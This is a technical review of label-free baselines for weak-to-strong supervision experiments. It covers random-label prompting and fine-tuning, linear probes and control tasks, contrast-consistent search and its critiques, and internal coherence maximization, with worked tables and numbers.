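On GSM8K, the randomly labeled examples may have clarified the task, corrected a lean towards "True" or "False", or both. They can't have taught the model the answer format, because the researchers only compared the probabilities of those two words. A model that gives "True" the higher probability for nearly every solution will score about 50% on a balanced test, even if it gives correct solutions a higher probability of "True" than incorrect ones. Examples split evenly between the two words could correct that lean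 and raise the model's accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers could check how often the model ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, since a constant lean doesn't affect the ranking.

The other 7 points on GSM8K depended on correct labels, but I'd guess that most of that gain is also elicitation rather than new mathematical knowledge. Sixteen true-or-false labels contain at most 16 bits of information, far too little to teach a model to check arithmetic. But they could help show the model what counts as correct. Wen and colleagues' ground-truth labels for this dataset took into account the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and a model could learn that convention from a few accurate examples.

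Two results limit how far these percentages generalize. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to predict the gender of a blog's author, random-label prompts did significantly worse than a zero-shot prompt. The percentages also depend on the accuracy reached with true labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 true labels instead of about 2,000, accuracy rose by roughly another 10 points. Their label-free methods did not improve as much, so the share those methods recovered fell.

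### Fine-tuning on random labels

Shrivastava and colleagues also report that fine-tuning recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on true labels. The training labels were the model's own judgments, not random labels. The researchers put randomly labelled examples in a prompt, had the model judge 512 new training items, fine-tuned it on those judgments, and repeated the process with the updated model. The random labels only got the model started, and the labels it trained on contained whatever it knew about the task. The method therefore belongs with the other forms of self-labelling.

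Fine-tuning a model on random labels can do more damage than putting them in its prompt. Random labels in a prompt leave the model's parameters unchanged, so a better prompt can still draw out what the model knows. In fine-tuning, every random label changes the parameters, and a long run can erase that knowledge. A short run might still help, because the model could learn to answer with one of the permitted words before it loses much knowledge. Researchers who use this control should therefore report its score at several points in training.

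One of the few direct tests in language models is in an appendix to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). Symbol tuning fine-tunes a model on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that the model has to work out the rule from the examples. As a check, the researchers tuned 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's Flan-PaLM with a random symbol assigned to every example, which left no rule to find. In tests where the labels had no natural meaning, these models did the same as or worse than the same models without symbol tuning. They did worse in tests with meaningful labels.

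This is good evidence that the gains from ordinary symbol tuning depended on the pairing of examples and symbols, but weaker evidence about random-label fine-tuning in general. Flan-PaLM had already been instruction-tuned, so it had little left to learn about formats, while a base model with a poor zero-shot score has more to gain from random-label fine-tuning. The tests also measured how well Flan-PaLM learned from new examples rather than how well it did the trained tasks.

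*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) comes close to testing random labels on the task the models were trained on. It flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the positive or negative labels on Yelp reviews and fine-tuned three models on the result. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No fine-tuning | True labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
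| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, each label carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the right answer, compared with one bit for a true label on a balanced task. GPT-2 and Llama-2 still scored far above the labels' 60% accuracy, but Qwen2 finished 12 points below its score before training on these labels. Qwen2 could already produce usable answers, so training on noisy labels could add little and could damage what it already knew.

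The figures are rough. Llama-2 does better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which must be an accident of the run. The experiment also stopped short of flipping 50%, where the labels would be random and contain no information about the right answers. Extrapolating to that point would be a mistake, because even with 40% flipped, a large enough dataset still contains plenty of information, since the errors average out.

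Other experiments make the training data incorrect in different ways. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model only on worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Average accuracy across its benchmarks was 63.1%, 3.2 points below training on correct solutions. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the solutions lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered it far more. The model seems to have learned how to structure a long chain of reasoning, which it could do even from solutions with wrong final answers. These solutions differ from random labels because they may still contain many correct steps.

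*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on replies alone, with the instructions deleted. This can directly teach a model what good replies look like in general, but not which reply suits which request. The models still followed instructions, so the link between request and reply must have come from pretraining. This finding is the fine-tuning counterpart of Min and colleagues' result.

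I would put less weight on a similar-looking result in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels. On other tasks, this model did as well as one trained on the correct labels or slightly better, but neither could really do the tasks. On IMDB film reviews, the model trained on wrong labels scored 48.8% and the one trained on correct labels scored 48.7%, about what guessing gets when there are two possible answers. On GSM8K, they scored 4.0% and 3.3%. With both models performing this badly, comparing them can't show whether correct labels help.

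### How a poor prompt lowers the baseline

Zero-shot baselines can be misleadingly low. In the table above, GPT-2 scores 0.1%, while random guessing would get about 50%. The model had to write out its answer, and it presumably wrote something other than the two permitted words. A researcher who used 0.1% as the starting point would credit the training labels with 91 points, even though random guessing would account for about 50 of them.

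Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of the improvement from instruction tuning could come from learning the answer format. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on hundreds of tasks with written instructions and tested it on tasks it had not seen. On the classification tasks, the untuned model got 12.8% right. After training on one example from each training task, it got 43%, about the same as picking at random from the permitted answers (42.6%). The same training raised the share of outputs that were permitted answers from 27% to 97%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so guessing in the right format would account for about 30 of the 39 points gained.

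A simple remedy is to let the model choose only among the permitted answers. When Kung and Peng did this with T0, an instruction-trained model, its score on the classification tasks rose from 34% to 51% with no further training. This took it from below the guessing baseline to above a rival model that had seemed much better. Any label-free baseline should restrict answers this way, and none should be lower than guessing, because guessing needs no labels either.

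A prompt can also have faults that are very hard to see. While reusing the code behind Wen and colleagues' study, Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that its prompts ended in a space. Llama models process text in chunks called tokens, and the token for a word usually includes the space before it. A separate space token therefore rarely comes before a word in ordinary text, though it often comes before a number. In Shrivastava and colleagues' example, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but continues with a distance in kilometres if a space is added at the end.

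In the experiments, the model was supposed to choose between "True" and "False", but the stray space made numbers more likely than either word. The researchers still got an answer by comparing the probabilities of the two words, though neither was a natural continuation. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random-label accuracy more.

Wen and colleagues describe their zero-shot prompt as highly optimized, and they based it on one that Anthropic had used for its own base models, so readers of the paper would not have suspected the space. The published scores for their own method came from prompts with the same format, so those scores may also be too low. Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun the method successfully to find out. Comparing the old method with the new baselines is therefore a little unfair to the old method.

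The size of the problem is clearest on the author-gender dataset. In the earlier study, zero-shot prompting was about 65% accurate and prompting with true labels was 80% accurate, leaving a gap of about 15 points that labels might fill. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, a gap of about 3 points. They aren't sure why the gap shrank, but suggest that the prompt format may be part of the reason.

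A mistake like this nearly always favours the supervisor. Researchers usually work on the student's training procedure until it succeeds, but a disappointing baseline looks like a finding, so they have no reason to search for a bug. Fine-tuning can also make up for a bad prompt, because the student learns to answer in whatever format it is given. The prompt then lowers the baseline's score by several points but barely affects the student's. Before trusting a low baseline, researchers can check which tokens the model rates as most likely. If these are numbers instead of "True" and "False", the prompt is broken.

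### What a random-label prompt cannot rule out

A low score with random labels may reflect a limit of the prompt rather than the model. On GSM8K, a model reached only 61% with random labels in the prompt, but did better when its own predictions replaced them.

People also have to choose the examples, label names and class balance for random-label prompts, and the true balance may be unknown in a real problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-shot and random-label prompts as standard baselines on datasets built without such conveniences. In some of these datasets, a feature such as political leaning is more salient to the model than truth. Random labels can't show which of the two features the user wants, though even a mediocre supervisor's labels might.

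The control also cannot distinguish understanding from memory. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the pretraining data, a couple of examples in the right format may be enough for the model to recall them. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama because its pretraining data is not public. This distinction does not affect whether the supervisor's labels were necessary, but it matters a great deal for predicting what would happen on a problem that no human has solved.

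Shrivastava and colleagues compared random labels with true ones, without a weak supervisor. The gap between the two, about 1 point on Alpaca and about 7 on GSM8K, is the most a supervisor could add through a prompt, unless its labels somehow worked better than true ones. Where a supervisor would fall within that range is unknown. The limit also applies only to prompts. Fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels could add more, just as 30,000 true labels added more than 2,000 did. Measuring what a supervisor adds would require testing weak, true and random labels on the same model, with the same prompt and training budget. Burns and colleagues included weak and true labels in their 5-shot test, but not random ones.

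## What do probes of a model's activations show?

A prompt can fail for reasons that have little to do with what a model knows, such as a stray space at the end. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output, instead of relying on its written answer. If a probe can recover the right answers from a strong model that has never seen the weak supervisor's labels, the model probably didn't need those labels to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

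### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers. To find out whether a model's activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers train a linear probe:

1. They freeze the model, so that its parameters stay the same throughout.
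2. They run labelled examples through it and save the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, plus a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability.
4. They measure the probe's accuracy on new examples.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the fitted weights were 2 and −1 with a constant of zero. An example with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 2.5 and a probability of about 0.92. One with activations of 0.5 and 2 would get a total of −1 and a probability of about 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and examples further along it get higher probabilities.

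### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is trained on labeled answers, so a high score has two possible explanations. The activations may already separate right from wrong, or they may contain only the information needed to do so, which the probe learned to combine. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input.

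"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" used a control task, which has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task but random answers. The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using 45 tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. The model can't have learned these pairings in pretraining, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

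Suppose a test has 1,000 words and ten equally common tags, and 900 of the words also appeared in training. A probe that memorized the random tag of every training word would get those 900 right and about 10 of the others by chance, for a control score of 91%. If it scored 95% on the real task, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and memorization could explain most of its success. A probe that scored 94% on the real task and 40% on the control would have a selectivity of 54 points, which is much better evidence about the model.

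Hewitt and Liang's own results came from ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points of accuracy over the linear probe but lost most of the selectivity. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one memorized enough random tags to score 71.2%. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify which word is present.

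Later work questioned the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal control model is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt scored 74.48% on the control. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects both how hard the task was to learn and how well the probe finally performed.

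Control tasks are harder to adapt to the true-or-false questions common in weak-to-strong experiments. Hewitt and Liang's control worked because the same words appeared in training and testing, so a probe could score well by memorizing, but whole questions rarely repeat. If researchers shuffle the labels across questions and test on new ones, even a very powerful probe will score about 50%, so they can't use the control to tell whether the real probe learned the task from its labels.

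Shuffling labels can still expose a shortcut if the shuffled data keep it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into the model would recover the right answer. Activations from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. Measured in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, margins that position can't explain.

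None of this fully answers the original objection. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes random-reward training as a substitute for labelled probes, treats the objection as still open. For weak supervision, researchers can limit the problem by training the probe on few examples, since Hewitt and Liang found that less training data made their part-of-speech probes more selective. They can also fit the probe without labels.

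### Probing before and after training on weak labels

A probe can also measure what fine-tuning does to a model. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the strong model's final activations and averaged the results over some of their language datasets:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on true labels, with no fine-tuning | 72% |
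| Fine-tune on weak labels, then train a probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tune on true labels | 82% |

The ten-point gap between the top and bottom rows indicates that a linear probe can't extract everything the model can use. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe closed six of those points. Both probes were trained on true labels, so the difference must come from the activations. Burns and colleagues conclude that the weak labels, mistakes included, made the true distinction easier for a linear probe to extract. The second probe's 78% accuracy was clearly higher than that of the ordinary student fine-tuned on weak labels, so the fine-tuned model seems to contain better information than its answers reflect.

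The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on weak labels changed the representation. It doesn't show how much of the change depended on the labels being informative, because fine-tuning also exposes the model to a lot of text from the task. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on online reviews, without sentiment labels, made sentiment prominent in a model's activations.

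The missing control is to fine-tune the model on the same examples with random labels, then train the same probe on true labels. If that probe scored 77%, the information in the weak labels would account for only one of the six points, and exposure to the task would explain the other five. If it scored 72%, the information in the weak labels would account for all six.

Results from image models suggest that this control could either leave a model with useful features or erase them. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each picture, still learned useful features. Only the last part of the network memorized the random labels. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) started from pretrained networks and found that fine-tuning changed their activations more as the labels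 became more random, and erased structure they had already learned. The second case is closer to weak-to-strong training, where the student is also pretrained, but results from image classifiers are weak evidence about large language models.

The choice of layer may also matter. Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, which the model uses directly to predict the next token. If a middle layer already represented the answer more clearly, a probe there might have scored above 72% without fine-tuning. Part of the six-point gain would then come from moving information to the last layer rather than from improving that information.

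Yao and colleagues did find a link between linear representations and weak-to-strong success. Across their pretraining snapshots, students trained on weak labels did better when the model represented the relevant concept more linearly. But linearity and student performance both tend to improve as pretraining goes on, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

### Probes trained on weak labels

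If a strong model already represents the right distinction, a probe trained on weak labels might find it without fine-tuning. A simple, heavily restricted classifier should also have difficulty reproducing a supervisor's more peculiar mistakes. EleutherAI tested this idea on Llama 3 8B, using labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and activations from layer 16 of 32. It used a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labelled each example based on the labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations.

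EleutherAI tried using the probe's predictions directly as answers to the test questions. It also used the probe to change the training data before fine-tuning a student, either by dropping the examples (usually 10%) on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, or by replacing all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. All three approaches generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Direct probe predictions occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets, and some PGR values were so low that EleutherAI cut them off the graph. Changing the layer, the number of neighbours or the strength of the restriction produced no clear improvement.

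The probe and the student learned from the same weak labels, so comparing them reveals little about how much the labels contributed. The comparison does suggest that training a simple classifier on a frozen representation is a poor substitute for fine-tuning. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. EleutherAI interprets the results to mean that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but the probes can't establish it, because a better elicitation method might exist.

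### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a probe that needs no labels during training. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, relies on the fact that a yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair.
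2. Run both versions through the frozen model and save their activations.
3. Normalize the two groups separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, choosing the weights that minimize a two-part loss.

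If p and q are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions, the loss for one question is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term on the right rewards it for making one of the probabilities small.

| p ("Yes" is true) | q ("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
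|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group has "Yes" as its answer. A probe that gets every question right has the same training loss as one that gets every question wrong.

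The loss doesn't determine the sign, so researchers have to choose it some other way. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both signs against the test labels and reported the better result. They also sketched a way to choose the sign without labels, using statements joined by "and". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, uses its training labels to set the sign. Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS score over both signs and all layers, which uses more information from the labels than choosing the sign alone.

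CCS as researchers usually score it isn't strictly a label-free baseline, because they use labels to choose the probe's sign. But the sign is only one bit, and even a poor supervisor could provide it. Suppose a CCS probe with the right sign is 90% accurate, a supervisor is 60% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on about 58% of questions. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so choosing the sign that agrees more often with the supervisor would nearly always work. Thousands of weak labels might then contribute only that one bit, though the probe would still need it.

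CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 62.8% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues also calibrated the zero-shot prompt by moving its threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side, which raised its accuracy to 67.2%. Correcting the prompt's lean towards one answer therefore removed about half of CCS's lead. CCS closed 4 of the 16.5 points between the calibrated prompt and the supervised probe, or about 24%.

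A probe can be most useful when a model's written answers are misleading. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by this kind of prompt, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

### How well does an untrained probe do?

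Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran a control that the original study had left out. He gave CCS probes their usual random starting weights, skipped the training, and scored them the same way as trained probes. On some easy datasets, these random probes averaged 75%.

Choosing the better sign on the test set guarantees at least 50% accuracy, but it can't explain a score that high. For a probe that guesses independently on each of 400 balanced questions, it would raise the average to only about 52%. The rest must come from the contrast pairs and the normalization. Normalization removes the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No", so much of the remaining difference within each pair may depend on which version is true. If the part related to truth is large enough, many random directions will pick up some of it.

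Roger tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J only on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so random probes would probably do worse on harder tasks. Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, replied that he doubted the result would hold for most models and datasets. He also noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. However, an untrained probe already achieves 25 of the 45 percentage points above guessing. Canavan and colleagues now include a random probe among their standard baselines, choosing its sign by AUROC.

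Other comparisons suggest that the consistency term contributes little. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and has no term for logical consistency. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites Scott Emmons's analysis of the original CCS results, in which PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. In the paper's own experiments, the two methods agreed on more questions than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

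In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each part of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7b, the full method scored 87–100%. Probes trained with only the confidence term scored 81–100%, and those trained with only the consistency term scored 60–70%. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Those directions often match the difference the contrast pairs were built to bring out, which helps explain why PCA does so well.

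CCS is less dependable on other datasets. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. Average accuracy at the answer token ranged from 100% on a set of comparisons to 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset it was 79% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the accuracy of a single run could be far from the average. They also derived a version with an exact solution, which matches CCS fairly closely and doesn't depend on the starting point.

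### Is the direction it finds the model's knowledge?

CCS can score well using many different directions, so a high score doesn't mean that it has found the one place where a model stores what it knows. Roger repeatedly trained new CCS probes, requiring each direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Burns replied that these directions may be interchangeable for practical purposes if they sort the questions in roughly the same way.

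The probes often failed to satisfy the property that CCS is based on. Roger found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test questions than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input, which would have a loss of 0.2. They could assign high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No". Their answers were still often correct because the final prediction averages the two probabilities, and the probe usually gave the right version a higher probability.

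Some of Roger's results are more favourable to CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did nearly as well as separate probes for each one, so the method isn't just finding a different quirk in every dataset. For GPT-J, last-layer accuracy sometimes dropped sharply when extra words such as "That's right!" followed the answer, and probes eight layers earlier did better. This supports the worry about relying on final activations in the weak-to-strong probe experiment.

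Farquhar and colleagues raised a more basic objection by proving that, for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that tracks only that feature can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever the question contains an even number of words, and reverse them otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to one and are confident, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training will find it. That depends on which features the model represents prominently.

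Their experiments show that the problem can occur in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

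A more realistic version added a sentence stating whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word Alice used matched the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her beliefs.

In a third test, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. It did not state her opinion of the final example. Almost half of the CCS probes followed her pattern on new texts about companies but still did well on other topics. PCA and a clustering method mostly gave the correct topic, so CCS was more easily distracted than simpler methods in at least one case.

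These results weaken the claim that logical consistency identifies what a model believes. They matter less for using CCS as a baseline on an ordinary dataset. If an unsupervised probe gets 90% of sentiment labels right, researchers didn't need a weak supervisor to reach 90%, whatever the probe's direction represents. But they can't assume the same score on a task where some other feature is more prominent than the truth, so Canavan and colleagues test CCS on harder datasets.

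### How strong a baseline is an unsupervised probe?

Probes don't always beat prompts. Wen and colleagues found that CCS reached 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and only 53.0% on Alpaca, even when they chose the best layer and sign. The Alpaca score is barely better than guessing, but on the same dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues' prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of a prompt with true labels. A study that used CCS as its only label-free baseline would have credited the supervisor with knowledge that a simple prompt could elicit.

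On easier datasets, unsupervised probes can do very well. Shrivastava and colleagues compared CCS with a probe inspired by internal coherence maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' method for finding labels that predict one another. The new probe looks for labels that a linear classifier can easily predict from the activations. It performed about as well as CCS, and often nearly as well as a probe trained on true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two methods to both favouring a wide separation between the two groups of examples, so the more elaborate idea behind the ICM-inspired probe may add little here.

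However, a supervised probe can underestimate the accuracy a model can reach. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, a supervised probe scored 72%, while fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%. An unsupervised probe that scored 71% would have almost matched the supervised one, but a student fine-tuned on weak labels could still have beaten it by as much as 11 points before matching fine-tuning on true labels.

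## How far does a model get by labelling its own data?

A student fine-tuned on weak labels sees thousands of inputs from the task, and training can change its activations. A prompted or probed model has neither advantage. Researchers can give a baseline both by having the strong model label the training inputs itself and then fine-tuning it on those labels. This baseline lacks only the supervisor's information, so it is the most demanding label-free baseline.

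On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 61% when prompted with random labels, 67% with a CCS probe and 68% when prompted with 16 true labels. It reached 77% after fine-tuning on labels it had generated itself. A weakly supervised student that scored 75% would therefore beat the probe and both prompts but score below the model fine-tuned on its own labels.

Training a model on its own labels can make it more accurate if the wrong labels are less regular than the right ones. A model that labels 65% of examples correctly may follow a sensible rule most of the time and make errors for scattered reasons, such as odd phrasing. Fine-tuning picks up the rule more easily than the errors. But if the model makes the same kind of mistake every time, self-labelling will reinforce the mistake as part of the rule.

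### How internal coherence maximization works

The best-known method of this kind is internal coherence maximization (ICM), with which Wen and colleagues search for labels that are consistent and predict one another. The second property is called mutual predictability. To measure it for one example, they put all the other examples in the prompt with their current labels, and record the probability the model gives to this example's label. They then add up the logarithms:

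P = Σ log p(label of example i | example i, all other labelled examples)

If the labels follow a concept the model recognizes, such as correct arithmetic, each one is easy to guess from the rest and P is close to zero. Unfortunately, labelling every example "True" also makes each label easy to guess. ICM therefore includes consistency rules, which people write for each dataset. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, for example, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. The full score is

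U = α × P − I

where I counts the contradictions and α is a weight that starts at 50. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

An example with four items and made-up probabilities shows how the parts interact. A model has to label two answers to 7 + 5 and two answers to 9 + 4 as right or wrong, under the rule that exactly one answer to each sum is right. For simplicity, each labelling gives all four labels the same probability.

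| Labelling | 7 + 5 = 11 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 14 | Probability of each label | α × P | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | False | True | True | False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Half right | False | True | False | True | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Reversed | True | False | False | True | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All "True" | True | True | True | True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

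Mutual predictability puts the correct labelling well ahead of the other two consistent ones. But the all-"True" labelling has the best score of the four, because a penalty of 4 is too small to cancel its lead. Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem on real data, where maximizing the score still left many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
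2. Pick another example. The search favours unlabelled ones that share a question with an example it has already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the current labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

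The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard way to stop a search from getting stuck on a mediocre solution. With the published settings, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the start, but only 2% after 1,000 steps. It can also go back and relabel earlier examples. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

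The scoring also favours easy examples early in the search. Each added label adds a negative log-probability term to the score, so a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points and one with a probability of 0.6 lowers it by 25.5, unless the new label makes the other labels more predictable. At the starting temperature, the search would keep the first label about 59% of the time and the second about 8%.

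### How close self-generated labels come to true ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on labels from three sources. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (true labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (true labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (crowd labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 |

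The Alpaca result beats human supervision, but that supervision doesn't set an upper limit on performance. Each training label came from a single crowd worker, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. A model trained on cleaner labels might have done better than 68%.

On GSM8K, a weak supervisor could add almost nothing to ICM, because the model trained on true labels scores only 1.1 points higher. With 2,971 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so no experiment of that size could measure net recovery above this baseline. The gap on TruthfulQA is just as small, but the ICM score there is probably too high because the consistency rule revealed some information about the true labels.

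Labels from an outside model can be less useful than a model's own. Wen and colleagues labelled each example by majority vote over ten answers from GPT-4o, a commercial model with extensive training on human feedback. The Llama models still did better with their own labels on all three datasets.

Wen and colleagues tested whether any reasonably accurate labels would work as well as the ICM labels on these tasks. They took true labels and flipped some at random until the two sets were equally accurate. In prompts, the ICM labels did substantially better. By contrast, Burns and colleagues had found that a weak supervisor's mistakes did more harm than the same number of random ones. These results are compatible because a supervisor's systematic mistakes can teach the student a new wrong rule, whereas the model's own mistakes fit its existing concept of the task. Random flips conflict with that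 concept and make the prompt harder to interpret.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM on the human preference data used to train Anthropic's own assistants. In the first version of the paper, ICM labelled about 6,000 comparisons between replies. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. They also trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of their head-to-head comparisons, as judged by the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

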